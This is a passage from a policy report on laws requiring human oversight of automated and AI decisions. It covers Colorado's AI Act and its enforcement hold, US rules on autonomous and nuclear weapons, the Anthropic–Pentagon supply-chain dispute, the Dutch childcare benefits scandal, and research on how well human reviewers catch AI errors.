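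The Department of Law had offered to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind the Attorney General later and did not define those words. The objection is fair, because a company that has to hire and train reviewers needs a date it can plan around. A clear grace period would have left consumers only slightly less protected than an informal promise of leniency.

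Consumer advocates such as EPIC, whose counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing, had the opposite concern. In *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, argued that a right to review needs "more than an invitation to appeal". Thornhill said applicants need to learn why they were refused, look for mistakes and raise an objection that could change the result. Thornhill asked for reasons specific to each decision and records of what reviewers actually considered.

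The August draft already largely met those requests. Its specific reasons, disclosed scores and named data sources would give the tenant something to investigate. The store-card example is more open to criticism because the customer's review doesn't require anyone to consider her circumstances.

### xAI's lawsuit and the hold on enforcement

Colorado cannot yet enforce any of this. xAI sued over the 2024 Act in April 2026, and the U.S. Justice Department also filed a complaint. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing that Act, according to KPA, a workplace-compliance vendor. Lawmakers introduced the replacement bill four days later. The lawsuit may have hurried them, but the old law was also due to take effect in less than two months.

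KPA thought the new Act had removed the lawsuit's immediate practical effect, since the law xAI had challenged no longer existed. Later accounts contradict this. In October, Mills described enforcement as suspended, and in December, Staney wrote that it would remain on hold until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's challenge. Companies seem safe from enforcement for now, but they do not know for how long.

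The hold stops the Attorney General from enforcing the Act but does not repeal it. Companies' duties still begin on 1 January 2027, including keeping compliance records for at least three years after each decision. A landlord who keeps no records because nobody is enforcing the Act may struggle to defend his decisions if the state wins and the Attorney General later asks about them.

The hold matters to the tenant because she cannot sue under the Act herself. If her landlord ignores her request for a review in February, she can complain to the Attorney General, who may have to wait for the court to rule. Even if a ruling for the state had already ended the hold, the landlord would have 60 days to correct the violation. He had until 13 February to confirm her request, so he could leave it unanswered until at least 14 April without paying a penalty.

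## What does US law require where AI is used in weapons?

No American statute requires a person to approve each target before a weapon attacks it. The tenant in Colorado may wait months, but a person can still reverse the decision about her lease. Nobody can reverse a missile strike, so people have to catch any mistake before the missile lands. US requirements for human involvement therefore don't consistently increase with the stakes. In California, for example, only a clinician can deny cover for treatment as medically unnecessary.

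The EU AI Act has no such rule either. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Each member state makes its own rules for its forces, subject to the international law of war. The exclusion depends on the use, so if border police adopt an army's software for spotting people in drone footage, the Act applies to the police. The Act doesn't require an army to have anyone confirm a face match before it fires on the person identified, although a football club will need two trained people to confirm a match before its stewards turn someone away.

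### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, an internal policy of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department issued the directive, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

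The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. It therefore doesn't require a human in the loop. Suppose an officer launches an armed drone to search 20 square kilometres for half an hour and destroy any air-defence radar it finds. She has exercised judgment about the area, the time and the type of target, and she doesn't have to see the radar before the drone hits it. If the drone can't finish within the limits she intended, it has to break off or ask for further instructions.

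The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and the vagueness is deliberate. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted in an annotated copy of the directive that the wording had not changed since 2012 and was central to the US position in UN talks on autonomous weapons. At those talks in 2018, the US government said that no fixed level of judgment would suit every weapon and situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive's revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. A defence official described the revision as "a clarification, not a major change", according to the Department of Defense.

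The directive's strictest requirement is a review by senior officials, who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The reviewers are the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defence. They check, among other things, that the weapon has been tested realistically and that operators can exercise the required judgment. The deputy secretary can waive the senior officials' review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

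Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, don't need this senior review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon system* (2023) lists other exempt categories, including supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles. So weapons with a person in the loop, and some with a person on the loop, can skip the review, much as an employer in California can avoid the state's rules by giving a recruiter a larger role. A weapon with neither can still go into service if the senior officials approve it.

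The directive also does not cover cyber weapons, mines or systems that aren't weapons. Software that ranks 200 buildings as possible targets is arguably not a weapon, even if an analyst approves nearly all of them and aircraft bomb them that night. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* pointed out that the directive binds only the Defense Department. It does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police forces and border agencies.

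The department can rewrite the directive because it is the department's own policy. Congress has so far mostly asked to be kept informed. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires notice of changes to the directive, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the directive was still current in the summer of 2026, when senators proposed to build on it. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive needed an update because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

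### Nuclear weapons

American officials have used the stricter language for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Later texts repeat the idea with varying legal force.

| Text | What it provides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for fiscal 2025 | States as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision | The executive branch, but with no penalty or ban on funding |
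| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act (2023 bill) | Would bar federal money for a launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control | Nobody, because it did not pass |
| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Affirms that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Neither country in law, though both would pay a political price for breaking it |
| Senate committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 | Would prohibit using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | The Defense Department, if enacted |

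A ban on automated launch changes little for the military, since the president makes the decision and no commander is openly asking to hand it to software. Regulating the information the president receives before deciding is harder. If software wrongly reports 30 incoming missiles and he has ten minutes to respond, he may start a war by mistake even though he is fully in the loop. The Senate committee's ban would not prevent that. It also does not cover the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to prohibit in a separate bill in June 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

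### What the 2027 defence bill would add

Congress passes a defence authorisation act nearly every year, and the one for fiscal 2027 could put human control of conventional weapons into statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) contains a section headed "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense". By the Arms Control Association's account, the draft would require that:

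- operators can supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack;
- the weapon has fail-safes that allow manual control;
- operators receive adequate monitoring data;
- the system keeps records of how it selected targets;
- the department collects data on failures and near misses in one place.

The first three items resemble what Article 14 of the AI Act requires for a credit-scoring system. The draft would also write the directive's review into law, so a future secretary could not abolish it unilaterally. The Pentagon's testing office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The office may struggle to do this because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

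Much of this comes from Democratic bills that the Republican majority accepted into the draft. One was the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Mark Kelly. It defines "ultimate human responsibility" as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the context in which a weapon operates, to supervise or stop its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. Civilian laws could usefully copy some of the bill's provisions. The records would have to include what the operators did, which the AI Act does not clearly require. Operators would take regular tests of their ability to identify targets manually, and could report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal. A weapon would need retesting after a significant software update.

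The bill also leaves much room for exceptions. Its design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the duties to allow supervision, intervention and manual control apply "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could design a drone that nobody can contact after launch, then argue that intervention isn't appropriate for that design. The second qualifier is better read as covering only weapons that physically cannot be recalled, such as a shell in flight, but the text doesn't limit it to those.

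The committee's draft has a similar weakness. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes it as barring lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This is weaker than the ban described in the article's title. The draft would turn the directive's standard into law, with more detail about design, and the officer who launched the radar-hunting drone would probably still comply.

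Unlike the Senate draft, the House draft did not strengthen the requirements for human control, according to *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. But the House draft would require guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would cover software that recommends targets, including the software that ranks buildings, and the wording is close to Colorado's test for hiring tools.

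The House passed its bill on 22 July, and negotiators from both chambers released a compromise text on 8 December, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reported the deal the next day. The compromise becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Negotiators often soften or drop what one chamber proposed, so the Senate committee's wording needs checking against the final act.

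Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that Pentagon officials were already setting up a command for autonomous warfare, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it. The Senate committee also wanted such a command and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### Can a supplier set the rule?

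With no statute in place, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work, and Anthropic sued.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals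 court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The California case was about speech, and the appeals case was about whether the government could treat a supplier's control over its own product as a danger. Neither court decided how much human control a weapon needs. A supplier can apparently argue for limits in public, but it takes a serious risk if it can enforce them through its software.

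The government reasonably argues that it, rather than its suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. A commander should not discover during an operation that a supplier considers the mission a breach of contract. If suppliers set different limits, the rules on lethal force would vary with the software. A government, unlike a company's board, can also be voted out.

Anthropic's terms would not have overridden any democratic decision about autonomous weapons, because Congress had not made one. The Pentagon was defending its freedom to apply its own directive and to change it if it wished. A company may also have good reason to withhold a product from uses for which it thinks the product is unreliable. A contract's main weakness is that it protects so little. It covers only one supplier's models, the public may never see it, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that asks for no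 such terms.

The Senate committee's draft addresses both of Anthropic's concerns, surveillance and autonomous weapons. It would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, which is fairly close to what the company wanted, although the Arms Control Association found this limit less specific than other Democratic proposals. The draft is much further from what Anthropic wanted on weapons, because it would regulate autonomous weapons rather than ban them.

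### How much freedom does the military need?

The case for flexibility is strongest in defence against swarms. Suppose radar detects 40 attack drones three kilometres from a base, approaching at 40 metres per second, so that they will arrive in 75 seconds. An operator who needs five seconds to approve each shot can approve 15 in that time, so at least 25 drones get through even if every shot hits. The people on the base have a far better chance with an operator on the loop, who lets the guns fire by themselves and stops them if a friendly helicopter appears. Navies have relied on automatic guns like these against missiles for decades.

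Supporters of a binding rule can accept all of this. Kelly's bill expressly allows autonomous weapons that intercept incoming threats if their design includes human supervision. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but it would let states use others within limits on their targets, area and duration. Because of cases like the swarm, a law requiring approval of every shot would be a bad law. That doesn't mean a weapon sent to look for people needs the same freedom, since whoever sends it usually has more than 75 seconds to think.

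Lost communications are a harder problem, because an enemy who jams the radio link to a drone also cuts off its operator. A drone that needs approval for each attack then becomes useless when the fighting is worst. The directive already bars semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from picking new targets if they lose contact, but they can still attack a target that an operator has already chosen. Kelly's bill would require a fail-safe for manual control when a system is jammed, which is difficult to provide if the jamming has cut the only link. A duty to break off or return to base would make more sense. However, some attacks that a fully autonomous drone could have completed would be lost, and the soldiers who needed them would suffer the consequences.

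The military's remaining argument is that speed matters in general, because a force whose weapons wait for approval may lose to one whose weapons don't. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to the armed services committees, answers that safeguards are compatible with adopting the technology, and cites Vice President J.D. Vance's call to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands. That answer is inadequate, because waiting for approval does take time. A better one is that speed also multiplies mistakes. Software that misidentifies a lorry can repeat the error across every drone that runs it before anyone notices, whereas a person who misidentifies one makes a single error.

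Human Rights Watch was also concerned that the United States would lose exclusive control over autonomous weapons once they left the country. An American officer may have years of training in when not to launch the radar-hunting drone, but the directive doesn't bind a foreign army that buys it. Any limit meant to apply after the sale must therefore be in the drone's design or in the terms of the sale.

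## How do lawmakers justify these requirements?

The main argument for human control of weapons is that nobody can undo a missile strike. A bank or an employer can often reverse a bad decision, so lawmakers have had to give other reasons for requiring a person's involvement. Seven reasons recur: a person might catch errors, prevent discrimination, treat the individual with respect, take responsibility, hear a challenge, reassure the public, or protect professional judgement and jobs.

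Lawmakers mostly gave these reasons in preambles, impact assessments and staff analyses of bills, which create no legal duties. The binding text often achieves less than these reasons suggest. Colorado has hardly any published reasoning to compare with the binding text. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, its official statement of purpose, promises consumers an "effective, non-burdensome way to exercise their rights" but does not explain why a right to human review is worth having.

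### Errors and discrimination

Lawmakers most often argue that software makes mistakes a person might notice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), a staff analysis of the state's bill on medical denials, gives an example. A hospital trained models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients to predict which new patients were most at risk. One of the most accurate models recommended treating asthmatics as outpatients. It had learned only that asthmatics died less often than other patients. A doctor would know that this was only because pneumonia is so dangerous for asthmatics that they automatically got extra care.

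EU lawmakers reasoned similarly. In *Recital 61* of the EU AI Act's preamble (2024), they justified strict rules for AI in courts by citing the risk of "biases, errors and opacity". In *Recital 73*, they justified the two-person check of face matches by citing the "significant consequences" of a wrong match. To avoid needless delay, they allowed one of the two people to be the person operating the system.

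Article 14 serves this aim better than it serves the others. Overseers who understand a system's limits and can override it have much of what they need to catch errors. But the Act only requires that they be able to do so, and experiments are needed to find out how often they succeed.

Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to see, because it usually appears only across many decisions. Suppose an employer's software selects 40 of 100 men for interview and 25 of 100 equally qualified women. A manager who reads one rejected woman's application may find nothing odd, since the software also rejected 60 men. She would see the problem in the totals, which give an impact ratio of 0.63, well below the usual warning level of 0.8. A duty to review individual cases doesn't provide those totals. SB 1120 therefore also bans discriminatory tools and requires insurers to review their tools' results periodically.

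One of the Assembly committee's own examples shows that a person's presence may help little. A tool from 2007 advised doctors on whether women who had given birth by caesarean could safely have a vaginal birth next time. A 2017 study found that it rated Black and Latina women's chances lower than white women's. Doctors made the final decisions, but according to the committee they performed more caesareans on Black and Latina women as a result. By contrast, Amazon found that an experimental hiring tool was excluding women and decided in 2015 not to automate its hiring, according to a staff analysis in CalMatters' file on SB 947. Amazon discovered the problem by examining the system, not by reviewing one applicant at a time.

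Business groups argued that SB 947 would hold back tools that could "help combat bias in decision making". They have a point, since managers can be biased too. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied its AI Act proposal, also accepted that software might reduce discrimination by officials. This is a reason to compare tested software with the people it would replace, but it doesn't justify using untested software.

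### Respect for the person judged

The EU AI Act's Recital 27 draws its description of oversight from the expert group's 2019 guidelines, under which AI should be a tool that "respects human dignity and personal autonomy". At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Senator McNerney said decisions to fire or discipline workers belong with people who apply "judgment, context, and compassion".

This reason holds even if the software is accurate. A warehouse worker whom software has correctly identified as the slowest may still think her employer owes her another person's attention before firing her. Article 14 does not require the reviewer to consider her individually. California's rule on medical denials comes closer because a clinician must consider the patient's own history, though the clinician and patient may never speak.

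Lawmakers also wrote in Recital 61 that in court "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", but no article of the AI Act requires this. The Act classes software that helps judges apply the law as high-risk, so suitable people must be able to oversee it. A litigant who wants a human judge has to rely on other law, such as the right to a fair trial.

It is unclear how many workers now lose their jobs without a person considering the decision. SB 947's supporters cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a careers website, in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers. Of those, 20% (12% of all the managers) let it make final decisions with no human input. The survey counted decisions on pay rises as well as dismissals, so the share who let software fire people could be much smaller.

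### A chance to contest the decision

Human oversight may catch errors without giving the affected person a hearing. The European Parliament had wanted the requirements for high-risk AI to include a right to seek redress, but the European Commission left it out in 2021 because it expected the GDPR or a separate law on AI liability to cover the matter. The Commission proposed the liability law in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The final AI Act added a right to an explanation but still left reconsideration of decisions to the GDPR.

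Colorado's law serves this aim much better because the applicant can start the review and send evidence. California's SB 947 does less than its sponsors wanted. The Senate labour committee's analysis, also in CalMatters' file, includes the unions' complaint that nurses who find shifts through an app had few chances to appeal their pay or "even talk to an actual human". The final Act does not regulate pay or provide an appeal.

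### Responsibility and public trust

Both the Biden and Trump memos on federal AI call for human "accountability" as well as oversight. This can mean that a named official has to explain a decision, or that someone has to pay for a mistake. The Trump memo, M-25-21, provides little of either to the people affected, since it gives them no individual notice or right to sue. The EU AI Act is clearer about who pays. If a bank uses AI to make lending decisions, for example, fines fall on the AI provider or the bank, not on the loan officer.

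Lawmakers seek public trust in AI partly for economic reasons. The Commission wanted to give citizens "the confidence to embrace AI-based solutions", and Article 1 of the Act lists promoting the "uptake" of trustworthy AI among its purposes. The Commission's impact assessment cited the market for face recognition as an example. In March 2020, a forecaster predicted that the market would grow by 14.5% a year, but in June, after complaints of discrimination, IBM left it, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police.

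In the Commission's public consultation, 63% of respondents called human oversight very important and 3% called it unimportant. More of them, 72%, considered clear liability and safety rules very important, yet lawmakers adopted the oversight requirement and abandoned the liability law. People who answer consultations, however, are rarely typical of the public.

The trust justification depends on the others, since people are right to feel reassured only if overseers do catch errors or hear complaints. If overseers do neither, a mandate that increases confidence makes matters worse, because people will be less careful about systems that can still harm them.

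### Professional judgement and jobs

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1120, argued that medical professionals who understand each patient's situation "need to have the final say". Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis that medical research can change a recommended treatment before anyone updates the software.

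The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill. Doctors gain from a rule that reserves decisions for them, though that doesn't make the rule wrong. Health insurers, who also had an interest, opposed the bill unless legislators removed the requirement for a clinician's final approval. Existing law already allowed only qualified clinicians to deny care as medically unnecessary, so the bill largely confirmed that this restriction applied to software too.

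Concern about job losses has influenced the politics more than the law. The Senate labour committee opened its background on SB 947 with forecasts of jobs lost to AI, and McNerney complained that employers use these systems to "surveil, manage, and replace workers". But SB 947 does not limit redundancies. It creates some review work, which an employer could give to an existing manager.

### What happened in the Dutch benefits scandal

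People on several sides of this debate cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked later whether they qualified. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. For part of that time, the score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and unlawful, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for this and related uses of nationality data.

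The humans in the loop were officials who reviewed high-scoring applications. According to *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty International, they got no information about why the model had given those applications high scores.

Officials then did much of the damage. If parents had made a small mistake, or could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the tax authority often reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A mother who received €12,000 but could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her share might have to repay all €12,000. Officials labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans. They also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency, and those investigations did not depend on the model. The country's highest administrative court accepted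 the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, many fell deeply into debt, and the government resigned in January 2021.

Supporters of stronger oversight conclude that the reviewers needed to know the reasons for a score. Sceptics reply that people chose the all-or-nothing policy and judges upheld it, so more human involvement would hardly have helped. Others, including Amnesty, blame the model's design and want to keep nationality out of such models.

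The sceptics are right about the repayments, which did the most harm. A perfectly informed reviewer might have cleared many of the parents the model flagged, but when she found a €200 gap, she would also have needed the authority to reclaim €200 instead of €12,000. Article 14 lets an overseer disregard a system's output, but it gives her no power over the policy that the system is used to carry out. The point about design is also strong, because an official reviewing a single file could not have seen that the model treated foreigners differently.

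### One reviewer, nine roles

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish nine roles a person might play. The table lists them, with suggested requirements for each role in the last column.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and cases that don't fit | Evidence beyond the output, and power to change it |
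| Resilience | Stop the system or take over in an emergency | Live monitoring and practice |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An understanding of how the result came about |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Time to listen to that person |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Real control over it |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has attended to human values | Very little, so the role is easy to abuse |
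| Friction | Slow the process down | Permission to delay |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job in human hands | A job |
| Interface | Help people to deal with the system | Knowledge of the system and contact with users |

A single mandate often assigns several of these roles to one person. Suppose the bank tells its loan officer to check refusals, sign them and answer complaints. To correct errors, she needs the nurse's payslips, and to protect the nurse's dignity, she probably has to speak to the nurse. She also has a reason to defend a refusal she signed, so she is a poor choice to hear the complaint. The independence rule in *Goldberg v. Kelly* avoids that conflict.

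Roles can also conflict over how long a review should take. A person provides useful friction only by slowing decisions down, but in Recital 73 lawmakers wanted the two-person check to cause no "unnecessary burden or delays". At two minutes and 15 seconds per refusal, the loan officer might have time to correct an obvious mistake, but not to hear the applicant's case.

In one of McNerney's examples, a system wrongly dismissed a software developer after a previous manager, who had himself been laid off, did not renew the developer's contract in a new computer system. The developer's manager at the time of the dismissal had the information but no authority, and could do nothing, according to the Senate committee's analysis.

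Crootof and colleagues recommend that policymakers regulate the whole "human-in-the-loop system" instead of carelessly inserting a person. They warn that a human and a machine working together may not just combine their strengths, but can also have weaknesses that neither has alone. For the bank, their advice would mean first deciding whether the officer is there to catch errors or to hear applicants, then giving her the time and information for that role and appointing someone else to the other.

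### Should anyone have a right to a human decision?

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq doubted that such a right had a general justification. He examined four possible grounds:

- **Accuracy.** If software makes fewer mistakes than officials, a right to an official produces more mistakes overall.
- **Participation and reasons.** Officials make many decisions without hearing anyone, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones.
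- **Individual treatment.** People also judge others by generalising from past cases.
- **Harm to others.** Automated decisions may have bad effects on society, but so may human ones, and a personal right to a human decision is a poor remedy for either.

He proposed a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Roughly, people could sue to make a system's owner properly test it and adjust it for accuracy and fairness. The nurse would have no right to a loan officer's review, but she could challenge a model that systematically underrated recent immigrants.

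The pneumonia model complicates this proposal because it was among the most accurate models the hospital tested. Checking it against past deaths would have confirmed its prediction that asthmatics were at low risk. Finding the error required someone who knew why those patients had survived. However, people found it during testing, before the model had harmed anyone, so the example supports having doctors examine the model more than having a doctor approve each result.

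A more serious problem is that a rejected applicant would struggle to prove that a system is badly calibrated, because calibration is measured across thousands of decisions and she sees only her own. To use Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision, she would need the data and a statistician, or a regulator who had both. To request human review, she only has to write a letter. That is a good reason to keep individual review even where software usually decides better than people, though it justifies a right of appeal rather than a person in every decision. Huq also argues against a general right to a human decision, which leaves room for specific rules such as the EU's requirement that a person decide before a platform closes a courier's account.

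### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame for failures they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the automation they had to work with.

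A more recent case fits her description well. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking away from the road. US investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and its failure to guard against drivers' overreliance on automation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

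Elish's argument allows for holding operators responsible, but it requires courts and employers to ask how much control the operator really had. The operator in this case was supposed to watch the road. If operators never faced consequences, some would stop paying attention, and the people they are there to protect would be worse off.

Recent legal work tries to turn that question into a test. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) summarises a comparison of Spanish and French law, which proposes four conditions for effective human control:

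- access to the relevant information;
- a working understanding of the system;
- a real possibility of contradicting it;
- effective power to intervene.

A loan officer with two minutes and no payslips would fail the first condition and probably the third, so her signature alone should not make her liable. But Silva Urdaneta does not automatically shift liability to the bank or the software firm. A court would have to establish who controlled the relevant conditions and whether better oversight would have changed the outcome. French courts can award damages for a lost chance. If a proper review had a 30% chance of preventing a €10,000 loss, the award might be €3,000. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act could help a court decide what careful oversight looks like, although breaching them would not by itself establish liability.

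*Humans Outside the Loop*, an article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, goes further and proposes moving liability from the people who operate AI products to those who make the choices behind them, partly because developers often limit their own liability by contract. That would give the scoring firm a stronger reason to fix its model's problem with short credit histories. It would be less fair if the bank had ignored the firm's instructions, so some division of liability according to each party's control seems unavoidable.

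EU law does not yet settle this. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets an injured person claim without proving fault. But it compensates only injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. A patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software may therefore have a claim, but the nurse who cannot get a loan will not. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warned that human involvement should not serve "to deflect accountability for the system's decisions".

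### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

The legal scholar Ben Green raised a fundamental objection to these requirements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises his argument. Green reviewed 41 policies and found that they often expected people to do things that research suggests they cannot do reliably. Such policies may give false reassurance about flawed or controversial systems. For example, an agency can answer criticism of a risk score by promising that an official will always make the final decision, without anyone having to show that the score works.

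The Commission's impact assessment gives this charge some support. For sensitive uses of AI in the public sector, the Commission proposed safeguards, including "meaningful human oversight", so that there would be no need "to prohibit outright" uses that could also be beneficial. Oversight was thus part of the case for allowing these uses, but the Commission cited no evidence at that point that officials could provide it. It also acknowledged that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce.

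The Commission reasonably answered that some of these systems may help agencies direct scarce money to the people who need it, and that a ban would lose that benefit. Besides requiring human oversight, the AI Act prohibits some practices and makes providers of high-risk systems meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management. In Recital 66, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lawmakers called the requirements for high-risk systems "necessary" and wrote that no measure less restrictive of trade was reasonably available. But they made that claim about the requirements as a whole, which could be necessary even if one of them does little.

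Green's objection is stronger against laws whose main safeguard is human review. In its analysis of SB 947, the Assembly committee quoted Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, as saying that predictive AI "often does not work at all". One journalist got consistently high scores from a hiring tool by reading out an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. If a tool is that bad, the employer should stop using it rather than have a manager corroborate its scores. The committee also cited a study of 47 predictive uses of AI that called for developers and deployers to prove that their tools are not harmful. The final Act requires no such proof before an employer starts using a tool.

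Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, before the public or its representatives approve the plan. This would be slow, and an agency might keep a worse manual process while it gathered the evidence. But it would have forced the Dutch tax authority to explain why its model needed data on who was Dutch, and what an official was supposed to do with a high score that came without reasons.

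## Do human overseers catch the errors they are there to catch?

Green wants agencies to show that people can oversee an algorithm before the agencies adopt it. Much of the relevant research comes from medicine, where researchers can often check a doctor's answer against a known diagnosis. Overseers catch some of a machine's errors, but how many depends heavily on the task, the reviewer's experience and what other information she has.

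To learn whether reviewers catch an AI's errors, researchers have to look at the cases in which the AI was wrong. An experiment showing that doctors do better with AI than without it is not enough, because the whole gain may come from cases in which the AI was right.

### Are people and AI better together?

On average, people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If people alone averaged 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, people with AI would average about 65. In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did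 better alone.

The same researchers had found this pattern in older systems, most of them not generative. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as many mandates require. The combination fell short by 0.23 standard deviations, but the result depended on who was better at the task to begin with. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

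| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Across all the experiments, people and AI working together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were stronger, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. This is awkward for human-in-the-loop mandates, because organisations have most reason to buy software that outperforms their staff, and that is when adding a person made results worse in the experiments.

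These averages can't predict how one bank's loan officers would do. Results varied widely between experiments, and the few that tested the AI alone may not be typical. The averages also measure performance on the researchers' tasks, so they leave out the value of a hearing or an explanation.

An AI system can now be much more accurate than its human reviewer. In a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on simulated cases in which it could ask for information and order tests. On 304 complex cases, the system found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

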